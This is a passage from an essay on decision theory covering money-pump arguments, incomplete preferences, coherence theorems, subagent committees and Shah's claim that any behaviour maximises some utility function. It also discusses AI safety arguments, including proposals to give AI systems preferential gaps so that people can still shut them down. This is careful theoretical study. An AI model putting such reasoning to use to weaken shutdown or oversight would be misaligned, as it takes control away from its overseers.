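The resulting rule of precaution forbids giving up an option for a choice between a soured version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to that soured version. An owner who follows this rule keeps her egg and is safe from the Single-Souring Money Pump. But a trader who knows that she follows it can design another series of offers, in which the owner again starts with the egg.

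| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg less $1 | Egg less $2, or album | Accept as a precaution |
| Second | Egg less $2 | Album | Either |
| Third | Album | Album less $1, or egg | Accept as a precaution |
| Fourth | Album less $1 | Egg | Either |

If she refused the album at the third offer, she might later take the album less a dollar, so the rule requires her to accept it. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she could take either. If she refused the first offer, she might end up with the egg less $2, so the rule requires her to accept that offer and pay $1. She could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump. It assumes that if a gap remains when one option is soured slightly, it also remains when the other is soured slightly instead,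 because she has to be undecided between the egg and a soured album at the fourth offer.

This pump does force her to pay, but the rule of precaution is open to doubt. Gustafsson accepts that the rule has to apply even if she is certain that she would keep the album. It is hard to see what she would then be guarding against. A commenter on EJT's post similarly objects that she can make the later choice that leaves her no worse off.

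The same commenter also questions the third offer, using an apple and a banana in place of the egg and the album. Under the rule, an agent must take a banana rather than face a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, however unlikely she is to take the worse banana. If the apple and the original banana were equally good, a small risk of ending up with the worse banana could break the tie. If there is a gap between them instead, such a small difference need not determine her choice.

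Gustafsson thinks completeness requires only that people have a method for ranking any two options when they compare them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. It would be a strange requirement if people had to have ranked every pair already. Gustafsson's reading makes it possible to have complete preferences, but it isn't a reason to have them.

### A theorem that nobody has proved

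Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because such systems wouldn't pursue dominated strategies. EJT examined the cited theorems and found that none of them establishes that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

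- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem give conditions under which an agent's preferences have an expected-utility representation. They don't mention losses.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, and gives conditions under which they have the structure of probabilities.
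- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It applies to policies for choosing actions in the light of observations. Such a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent with gaps.

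Several commenters objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem in the usual sense. EJT replied that they could use the term as they liked, but that the argument about AI systems needs a theorem linking the lack of a utility function to dominated strategies. The literature instead offers money-pump arguments, which depend on disputable assumptions such as separability.

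He argues that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. When the owner of the egg accepts the album, she turns down the egg. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so the rule forbids her to buy it back for a dollar. She keeps the album, which she doesn't like any less than the egg.

The rule also protects her in the Precaution Money Pump. If she refuses to pay $1 at the first offer, she won't pay $2 at the second. If she refuses the album at the third, she won't take the album minus a dollar at the fourth. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the album or the egg, without paying. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, so refusing is now the cautious choice as well.

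A rule of this kind can make an agent with a cycle choose against her preferences. For example, it would make the candidate with the three contracts keep B when she prefers A−. EJT proves that an agent with gaps never has to choose against her preferences in this way, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows all the offers in advance and she uses backward induction.

Suppose she turned down X for a later choice between Y and Z. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z and the rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. Both results of giving up X would have been worse than X, so an agent who looks ahead would have kept it.

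Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He agrees that this policy would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. Suppose the owner planned to keep the egg but takes the album less a dollar at the fourth offer. The only reason not to plan on that trade was that she could have had the album for free. By the fourth offer she no longer can, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from her plan.

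Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents have no gaps in their preferences. The argument about AI systems is instead used to predict that advanced systems won't have any. That prediction requires the further assumption that such systems will ignore what they turned down earlier when they choose. A system that follows the rule takes those options into account, so it is a counterexample. This matters in practice to EJT, who proposes in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) training AI systems to have gaps so that they are useful and people can still shut them down.

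### What the rule costs

As first stated, the rule sometimes forbids sensible choices. Suppose someone chooses a ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing over $40, and the ticket loses. If a stranger then offers her $39 for the worthless ticket, the rule forbids her to accept, because she prefers the $40 she turned down. After a commenter raised a case of this kind, EJT restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime. The restricted rule allows her to accept the $39. She ends up with less than she could have had because of bad luck, not because of her preferences.

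Another objection is that an agent who follows the rule will appear to have no gaps in her preferences. Once the owner has chosen the egg over the album, she will always choose it over the album less a dollar, as if she had ranked them. EJT replies that she may still lack a preference between the egg and the album itself, even with a dollar added to either. He concedes that after enough varied choices she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, but thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

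The rule also requires her to remember what she has turned down, and one commenter asked whether an agent could put that memory to better use. A bigger problem arises when she doesn't know the later offers. If she gives up the egg expecting a choice between the album and something else, but then has to choose between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2, the rule forbids both. An agent without gaps in its preferences can also lose a dollar by making this mistake, so EJT blames the mistaken belief. Still, he has become less confident that predictions about how AI systems will behave should assume the systems know the offers in advance.

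His proof doesn't apply to the undecided coffee drinker, who has A ≻ B ≻ C and a gap between A and C, because her strict preferences aren't transitive. In an example from the discussion of EJT's post, she first chooses between A and C. If she takes C, she would then pay a penny to swap it for B and another penny to swap B for A, ending up with A less two pennies. If she knows this in advance, she takes A at the start and loses nothing.

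But suppose taking A at the start also costs a penny. She would still take it, since one penny is less than two. If A were free and she were simply choosing between A and C, she might well have taken C. So she pays a penny for A rather than take C with the option of trading it later, even though she could refuse every trade. EJT is inclined to call this irrational, but notes that her strategy isn't dominated. So we seem to expect more of a rational agent than avoiding dominated strategies.

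### Functions that must all agree

No single utility function can fully describe the egg owner's preferences, but two together can. One ranks the egg above the album, the other ranks the album above the egg, and a dollar is worth 1 in both.

| Option | Egg-first function | Album-first function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg less $1 | 9 | 4 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |
| Album less $1 | 4 | 9 |

She ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high a number. Both give the egg a higher number than the egg less $1, and the album a higher number than the album less $1, so she strictly prefers the egg to the egg less $1 and the album to the album less $1. The functions rank the other four pairs in opposite orders, so she has a gap in each.

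No single two-way function fits her, for the same reason that none fits the drinker who cares only about taste. A one-way function is possible, but it would have to rank either the egg or the album above the other, or rank them equally, and none of these rankings is part of her preferences.

The two functions also show how wide the gap is. If keeping the egg costs $5, the egg-first function assigns 5 to both the egg and the album, and the album-first function assigns 0 to the egg, so she prefers the album. Below $5, the two functions rank the egg and the album differently.

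The same method works for any transitive preferences over a finite set of options, though it may take more than two functions. It doesn't work for the undecided coffee drinker, whose preferences aren't transitive.

Each function gives every lottery an expected utility, and the agent prefers one lottery to another only if no function gives the first a lower expected utility. A commenter on EJT's post conjectured that such an agent behaves as if she rolled a die at the start to pick one of her functions and then followed it throughout. If the owner of the egg picks the egg-first function, she refuses the album. If she picks the album-first function, she accepts the album and refuses to trade back, so neither function leads her to buy the egg back.

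She loses money only if she changes functions halfway. Rabinowicz used this example to challenge the premise that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. The album-first function favours giving up the egg and the egg-first function favours buying it back, so there is a reason for each trade, but neither function favours making both. Gustafsson replies that the example relies on short-sighted choice, since an owner who foresaw the second trade wouldn't make the first. He adds that even if she wrongly expected to keep the album, the irrationality of the whole series wouldn't at any particular moment help her avoid completing it. A rule about options she has turned down would help her at the second trade, but only if she may take the past into account.

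### Subagents with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth treats each function as a member of a committee, and each member vetoes any trade that lowers its own utility. In one of his examples, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade any other pizza for one with both toppings, but it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

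Here, a missing preference means that the agent keeps what it has, so it will never give up the egg and then buy it back. An indifferent agent would swap the two pizzas back and forth as long as the trades were free. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. He avoids the problem of the undecided drinker by counting a chain of preferences from A to C as a preference for A over C.

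Wentworth wanted this model for systems whose behaviour depends on their history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states according to how she got there. She can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them. He argues that a financial market similarly has no single utility function, because its trades depend on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

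He also suggests that people may behave approximately like such committees. This would fit the popular idea that a person consists of many competing parts, but it wouldn't prove it, because an agent without separate parts could make the same choices as a committee.

Always keeping what one has can mean missing out on money. Suppose the committee owns the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. A committee that considers each trade separately will reject the first and miss out on the dollar. EJT raised this objection to Wentworth's rule. An agent with the same gaps in her preferences who looks ahead can accept the first offer, because she will end up with either the album, which she doesn't like less than the egg, or the egg plus a dollar, which she likes more.

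Wentworth came to think the problem was more general. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdraws his claim that nothing is wrong with incomplete preferences, and argues that the members of such a committee would do better by agreeing to complete the committee's preferences. For example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

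| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Their vetoes leave them with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If each gives up his veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

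If the second situation were three times as common as the first, David would refuse to sign this agreement. They would get pepperoni instead of anchovy three quarters of the time, and anchovy instead of mushroom a quarter of the time, so his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25.

*Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomizing the agreement. At three to one, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They still get anchovy three quarters of the time, but in the remaining quarter they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. If they keep making such agreements while there is something to gain, then once the lots are drawn they have preferences that a single utility function can represent.

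The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The same pattern rules out a two-way representation of acyclic preferences, so if the argument is correct, every committee without such a representation has something to gain from an agreement. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that gaps may not be a stable basis for making AI systems safe to shut down.

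But the friends' loss comes from their vetoes as well as their gaps. An agent with both their utility functions and no vetoes could adopt a policy of accepting both swaps, because both functions favour its results. She would respond to these offers as if her preferences were complete, but she could still have a gap between anchovy and pepperoni when she next had to choose between them.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. The friends look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade, which makes sense mainly if a designer or an evolutionary process has set their preferences in advance. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If David expects far more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no probabilities that both would accept.

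## Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function

The arguments so far all started from a list of possible outcomes for the agent, such as cups, contracts or hotel rooms, sometimes with a sum of money attached. The theorems don't specify what belongs on that list. In 2018 Rohin Shah used this freedom to argue that whatever an agent does maximises some utility function. If he is right, we learn nothing about an agent from hearing that it maximises a utility function unless we also know what the utility depends on.

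### A utility function for going in circles

Shah's construction defines utility over histories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, rather than over final states alone. Suppose we know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do next after any partial history. Each step scores 1 if the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the agent's utility is the total. An agent that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. Since every agent follows its own policy, every agent maximises a utility function of this kind.

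Suppose the hotel guest who prefers room B to room A, C to B and A to C earns a dollar a day and spends it every evening on moving to the next room, forever. Judged by rooms and money, she is wasting her wages, because every third evening she is back in the room where she started with nothing saved. But Shah's function gives each move a score of 1 and would give 0 to an evening on which she stayed put and kept her dollar, so she always gets the highest score.

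This also holds when the future is uncertain. Her score depends only on how she responds to what has happened, so she gets 1 every evening whatever the hotel does. Her policy therefore maximises expected utility no matter what she believes about the future. If an agent acts at random, the function can give 1 to every action it might take.

If the guest keeps moving for ever, her total score is infinite, and it would still be infinite if she skipped a move, so later evenings have to count for less, say half as much as the evening before. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out another problem. Suppose all evenings count equally, and the guest's policy is to move twice and check out on the third evening, which ends her history. Following the policy scores 3. If she stays on the third evening instead, she loses a point, but her policy also covers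 the evenings after that, and by following it then she could soon gain more than she lost. Staying could then score higher than checking out, even though she checks out. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

Shah's own examples are machines, such as a robot that just twitches. One commenter objected that even this robot could be a threat, because it might gather resources to protect itself from breaking down, which would stop it twitching. Shah answered that this objection applies to a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible. His robot could be a set of motors wired to a random number generator, and if it breaks down, the utility function that fits it assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment. The answer is correct, but it also shows that the function is of little use for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what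 the robot does.

### What the construction does to the theorem

The theorem that a cycle of strict preferences rules out a utility function still holds, and it applies if the outcomes are the three rooms. Shah doesn't suggest otherwise, and his function assigns numbers to something other than the rooms.

Once the outcomes are whole histories, an agent's choices can no longer form a cycle. In a world without chance, any two histories share a beginning and split at exactly one point. The agent reaches that point at most once, so it never chooses twice between the same two histories. It also cannot choose history 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Suppose 2 and 3 split from each other only after splitting from 1. At the first split, the agent chooses either 1 or whichever of 2 and 3 it would choose at the second. Either choice fits a ranking of the three histories.

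A simpler way to fit a utility function to any behaviour, which is easy to confuse with Shah's, is to assign every option a utility of 0. Whatever the agent chooses then has the highest utility available. This works even when the outcomes are just the rooms, provided that taking a room shows only that the guest ranks it at least as high as the one she left. If moving is free, she may be indifferent between all three.

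The constant function fails as soon as she pays, if we know that she prefers having a dollar to not having it. Write A1 for room A with the day's dollar still in her pocket and A0 for room A without it, and likewise for the others. Each evening she takes the next room without the dollar over the present room with it. For a utility function to fit, we would need

u(A1) > u(A0) ≥ u(C1) > u(C0) ≥ u(B1) > u(B0) ≥ u(A1),

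which is impossible. The strict signs come from her liking for money and the others from her moves. Shah's function has no trouble with the payments, because it gives rooms and dollars no value of their own.

| What the outcomes are, and what a move shows | Does a utility function fit if moves are free? | And if each move costs a dollar? |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and money; a strict preference | No | No, if she prefers more money |
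| Rooms and money; only that the new position ranks at least as high | Yes, a constant one | No, if she prefers more money |
| Whole histories | Yes | Yes |

So a stricter reading of choices gets rid of the constant function but does nothing about Shah's.

The Upfront Money Pump shows how hard it is to find a cycle in behaviour alone. The candidate pays at once for A−. If she had refused, she would have taken B at the second offer, and if she had refused that too, she would have taken C rather than A at the third. These choices fit the ranking A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, which has no cycle. Her payment is foolish only because she also prefers A to A−, and the dean never offers her a direct choice between those two. We infer that preference by assuming that she likes money here as she does elsewhere. An observer who saw only her responses to the dean, and assumed nothing about her other choices, could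 not show that she was irrational.

### The traveller who refuses to be a coward

The worry is much older than Shah's version. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces it to the 1955 paper that introduced Mr S. and his department head. Its best-known form is an example from John Broome in the early 1990s. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines it and the main attempts at a solution.

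Broome's traveller, Maurice, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. He doesn't think going to Rome to avoid them is cowardly, because visiting Rome is cultured. His preferences form a cycle, and he can explain each of them.

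The cycle disappears if we treat "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused the mountains" as separate outcomes. From best to worst, Maurice then ranks home having refused Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home having refused the mountains, so the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent his preferences. This seems a fair account of what he thinks. In a similar example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest prefers a large apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but takes the small apple when the only alternative is the large one. He doesn't seem confused, and "the large apple, leaving only the small one" is a natural description of what he is avoiding.

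The redescription also changes what a money pump proves. Suppose Maurice is at home, and a travel agent plays the dean's trick on him. For a small fee she will leave him in peace. If he refuses, she will offer him Rome, and if he refuses that, she will offer him the mountains and then go away. At the last offer he would choose the mountains over staying at home as a coward. At the second he would therefore choose Rome over the mountains, and so at the first he pays the fee, because he prefers home to Rome. If home is a single outcome, he has paid for something he could have kept for free. If staying at home as a coward is a separate outcome, he has paid for the best result open to him, because refusing all three offers would have left him with the outcome he likes least. This assumes that paying to avoid being offered the mountains is not also cowardly.

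Filipović argues that the finer description doesn't protect Maurice, because exploiters trade in trips and don't care how he describes them. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering holiday. He pays to exchange it for Rome, and pays again to go home. Then the travel agent offers him the mountains, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time to get his original holiday back. Broome had dismissed such a pump as unfair, comparing it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the travel agent knows nothing Maurice doesn't. But the scheme works only if Maurice is short-sighted. If he knows all the offers in advance, he will see that going home leads back to the mountains, and he will stop in Rome. In general, someone who looks ahead and can rank everything he might end up with will get the best outcome available, so he never pays for something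 he could have kept for nothing.

But this trick can remove anyone's cycle. Filipović invents an investor called Herb, who cares only about the return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. We can split Fiat into "Fiat, when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative was Volkswagen", put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, and his cycle disappears too. Any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can be removed in the same way, by putting "A rather than B" at the top and "A rather than C" at the bottom. Broome concluded that, without some limit on splitting outcomes, the requirement of transitivity is empty. Shah's construction splits outcomes as finely as possible, by separating them according to everything that led up to them.

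### Comparisons that never come up

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier argued that no behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences. To observe them, he reasoned, we would have to see someone choose X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third. But the Y she turned down and the Y she later took are different options, because they came at different times and may have differed in other ways that mattered to her. This holds even if we agree not to distinguish options by what else was on offer. Shah later said that Dreier's article contained essentially all the technical content of Shah's own argument.

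Dreier didn't infer that transitivity is empty, because he thought it also applies to what he called non-practical preferences, which compare things that nobody could ever have to choose between. After the redescription, Maurice has four outcomes, which make six pairs. He can face three of these choices: home or Rome, Rome or the mountains, and the mountains or home. The other three can't arise. For example, he can't choose between the mountains and "home, having refused Rome", because if he stayed home he would have refused the mountains instead.

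Transitivity still requires him to prefer "home, having refused Rome" to the mountains, since he ranks it above Rome and Rome above the mountains. So we can ask him whether he would rather stay at home than climb if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he says yes, his explanation is consistent with transitivity. If he says he would still go climbing, he has a cycle even under the finer description, and cowardice doesn't explain it.

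Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too. Herb only has to add that he would prefer Fiat, thought of as the alternative to Renault, to Volkswagen, and this imaginary preference doesn't make his choices look any more sensible. That is true, but the test does exclude people whose explanations clash with their other judgements, so people with odd preferences pass only if they are consistent.

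The test makes sense if preferences are judgements that explain choices, as most philosophers think. It is doubtful if preferences are dispositions to choose, because it relies on preferences between options that can't both be on offer. Dreier also thought "maximise expected utility" was misleading advice, because someone who violates the conditions has no utility function to maximise, and someone who meets them is already maximising one. He thought the advice should be to meet the conditions.

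### Which differences count

One response is to leave the description of outcomes to the agent. Mamou, in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), argues that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. This stops people from inventing distinctions after the event, but it still lets Herb count Fiat as two outcomes, because he really does mind which shares he turned down. As Filipović points out, the agent's interests then determine both what the outcomes are and how they are ranked. Whatever made Herb rank Fiat high on one occasion and low on another will also have made it two outcomes, so hardly anyone's preferences could turn out to be intransitive.

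Broome therefore wanted a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's own claims. His rule separates two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule in *Money-Pump Arguments* is almost the same, and treats two outcomes as one exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

The two rules give different results if rationality ever requires a preferential gap. Suppose it forbade anyone to rank a great friendship against a great discovery or to be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would then absurdly treat the two as the same outcome, because rationality would permit no preference between them. Gustafsson's rule treats them as different outcomes, and he gives this as his reason for preferring it. If his argument for completeness succeeds, though, rationality never permits a gap. Anyone who isn't required to be indifferent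 is then permitted to have a preference, so the two rules agree.

In the traveller's case, both rules depend on whether it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Broome thinks that if staying at home really would be cowardly, the cowardice makes it worse, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. If cowardice didn't matter, staying at home would be a single outcome, and Maurice would be as irrational as the candidate with the three contracts.

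The question is harder if Maurice says that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. Filipović doubts that Broome's rule can settle this case. The rule treats "home, feeling silly" as a separate outcome only if it is rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, which is what we were trying to find out. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't, so Broome would seem to need a list of permissible feelings.

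The candidate in the Upfront Money Pump can try the same defence. She can say that she prefers A− to B but prefers B to "A−, when I could have kept A", and so refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies, as he does to resolute choosers, that it is irrational to care about this sunk cost. Under his rule, the two versions of A− are therefore the same outcome, so her preference for A− over B applies to both, and she pays. Broome's rule gives the same result if we accept that judgement about sunk costs.

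She might answer that nothing is sunk yet when she hears the first offer, since she still has A. Gustafsson responds that she can foresee losing it. After a refusal nobody can pump her any more, so her ordinary preferences will take over and she will swap A for B. Whatever she does now, she won't keep A. A simpler point also supports him. If she takes B, she could still have kept A, so her regret about A counts equally against B and A−. A− differs only in the payment, which is already part of A−.

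Gustafsson doesn't think the past is always irrelevant, though. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson finds it plausible that the mother cares about fairness. If her preference is rational, his rule counts "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" as different outcomes, even though Abigail eats the same treat.

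The coffee cups raise a purely logical problem for his rule. If nobody can taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, rationality arguably requires indifference within each pair. Under the rule, A is then the same outcome as B, and B the same as C, yet A and C are different, which is impossible because identity is transitive. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell A from B indirectly, by comparing each with C.

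The rules also apply to Shah's function. When the guest returns to room A with no money, she is in the same position as three evenings earlier. If it would be unreasonable to care how she got there, the two positions are one outcome, so a function that gives them different numbers because of the route is inadmissible, and her preferences are cyclic again. If she were touring the hotel for pleasure, the route would matter, she would be getting something for her dollar each evening, and there would be no cycle.

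These verdicts are plausible, but none of them follows from a rule about how preferences fit together. On a view that goes back to Hume, no preference is irrational by itself, and only certain combinations are. Broome used the traveller to argue against this view. Without limits on splitting outcomes, he argued, no combination of choices is ever inconsistent, and with his limits, some single preferences are irrational. Gustafsson accepts this consequence. So an argument about cycles can't be more certain than the judgements it uses about what is worth caring about. Filipović adds that these judgements vary with the setting. What counts as cowardly depends partly on the culture, so two travellers with the same preferences and reasons could differ in rationality because they live in different places.

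Filipović would rather describe outcomes coarsely, as things people can choose and exchange, and give up transitivity as a universal requirement. Maurice then has cyclic preferences but may still be rational. If he finds home, Rome and the mountains all acceptable, he can take whichever comes first and stop there. The formal rule stays simple and strong, but we again have to judge which reasons are good in order to decide when it applies.

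### Functions worth writing down

Shah's critics mostly accepted his construction but denied that it matters much. In a reply to him, Ronny Fernandez distinguished between whether we can model something as a utility maximiser and whether doing so is a good idea. Suppose we want to send someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. We could send one that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world and works out which behaviour has the highest utility, where utility is 1 for the actual consequences of the robot's twitching and 0 for any others. The second program is longer and predicts no better. By contrast, we could calculate a chess program's next move by hand from its code, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do in its position if we were trying to win. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximiser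 is the best way to predict it.

By this standard, the guest's perfect record has no value, because the rule "she moves to the next room every evening" already predicts everything she does. Shah's function restates that rule and assigns a 1 to following it. His own idea that a utility function is a compact description of choices leads to the same conclusion, because the history-based function needs a number for every action after every history and so is at least as long as the policy it describes.

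Shah thought that Fernandez's criterion depends too much on who is predicting. He said that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the machines were pursuing goals, and that this gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Measuring the length of the shortest predictive program largely avoids this problem, since changing the programming language alters the length by at most a fixed amount. But the criterion is then hard to use. Another commenter observed that you can only find out whether a utility function predicts a system best by working out how the system behaves and comparing, and someone who has done that can usually answer the original question directly.

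Another critic argued that we usually know something about what a system uses up. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and the claim that it uses that energy efficiently could be false. The claim that everything maximises utility is trivial only when the notion of an outcome or a resource is trivial too. Shah agreed, saying that the resource is often obvious in a particular case and that information about how a system would act in other circumstances also gives the theory content. He was objecting to an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent.

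Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, also accepted the mathematics but thought Shah had attributed too strong a claim to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work he was criticising. In her view, Yudkowsky had claimed only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. She conceded that this claim has little content by itself, because any behaviour fits it without further restrictions. She concluded that theorists should look for better restrictions. Shah replied that it doesn't matter much what Yudkowsky meant, since readers came away with the stronger claim.

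### Health points

All these replies leave open what it means for an agent to have a utility function, as opposed to behaving as if it had one. Grace (2021) tried to answer this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, even though an observer may be able to make any behaviour look coherent. On this view, the guest who really cares about rooms and money is incoherent, whatever utility function an observer might invent for her.

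The AI researcher Richard Ngo answers that nobody has said what those inner preferences are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks Shah's objection applies to this definition too, because it is also based on behaviour. He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. It would be a mistake to conclude that each of us has a number of health points, even though the concept has something to do with health, since real people also die if they suffer enough damage.

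Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, used the analogy to defend utility. He argued that it would be a great advance to prove that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involves giving each patient a number of health points and deducting similar amounts for similar injuries, even if nobody had yet defined an injury. Ngo agreed that health points might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. He would still worry about anyone who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolism. Similarly, he thinks utility is the wrong concept for working out how to build a mind.

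His criticism is stronger against claims about what goes on inside an agent than against the theorem about cycles. An economist can test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function without taking a view on her mind, just as an insurer could test whether a points system predicts deaths without believing that the points exist inside people. Both need to decide in advance what they are counting.

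Shah says he aimed his argument at a chain of reasoning in which a superintelligent machine must be rational, so must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so maximises expected utility, so pursues goals that are dangerous to people. The reasoning fails because a machine that twitches also maximises expected utility. If we assume from the start that the machine cares about something, and that what it cares about is probably simple, he thinks the argument for modelling it as a maximiser works. But that argument then assumes the machine has goals rather than deriving them from its rationality.

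Grace proposed separating two steps in that reasoning. A machine might have goals weakly, in that some outcomes sometimes influence what it does, or strongly, in that it pursues them consistently and effectively. She thought that coherence arguments give anything with weak goals a reason to acquire strong ones. Shah accepted that this argument makes sense, though he didn't know how strong its effect would be. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, which doesn't follow from mathematics or logic alone. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Grace wrote as a summary after this exchange, explains his point. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Shah told her that the summary looked good.

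He expects that people will probably build advanced AI systems that have goals, and the way developers train such systems is one reason to expect this. He doesn't deny that a utility function over states of the world, rather than histories, would restrict behaviour, but he asks why we should assume that a system has one.

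## When only the final state matters

If utility may depend only on the final state, some behaviour fits only a utility function that rates every final state equally. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their theorem concerns a deterministic world that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent sees the complete state of the world and chooses the next state from those within reach. A policy specifies the agent's choice in every state at every step, including states the agent may never enter. Utility depends only on the state after the last step.

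Suppose a hiker will spend the night in one of three mountain huts, A, B or C, and cares only about which one. By the afternoon she will be at one of three junctions.

| Junction | Huts within reach | Her policy |
|---|---|---|
| North | A or B | A |
| East | B or C | B |
| West | C or A | C |

If this policy is optimal, A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A. The three huts must then be equally good, and any other policy would do just as well. If she went to A from the west junction instead, the last condition would become that A is at least as good as C, and the values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit all her choices.

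### Working backwards from the last night

The proof begins by assigning a value to every earlier state. A state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it, which we can work out one step at a time:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t+1) among the states S′ within reach of S.

If the huts are worth 2, 1 and 0, the north and west junctions are worth 2 and the east junction is worth 1. A policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses a next state with the highest available value.

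Suppose there are two car parks, each with a track to the north junction and a track to the east junction. The hiker's policy is to go north from one and east from the other. If both choices are optimal, the two junctions must be equally good. She would go on to A from the north junction and to B from the east, so A and B must be equally good too. Such equalities can be chained, and if they link every final state, all the final states must have the same value.

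Wentworth and Lorell also show that some non-uniform values fit if the chain leaves out some final states. They group final states that must be equally good into classes and number the classes by topological sorting, as with the tenant's flats. A class gets a higher number than another if the agent ever chooses it over the other.

The sorting fails if the classes form a cycle. Wentworth and Lorell reply that any cycle would be another inconsistent preference, but they define an inconsistent preference as opposite choices between the same two options. The hiker never does this, because each pair of huts is available at only one junction. By their definition, her three huts would be three separate classes, and none could be ranked highest. So the theorem is correct only if "inconsistent" also covers longer cycles.

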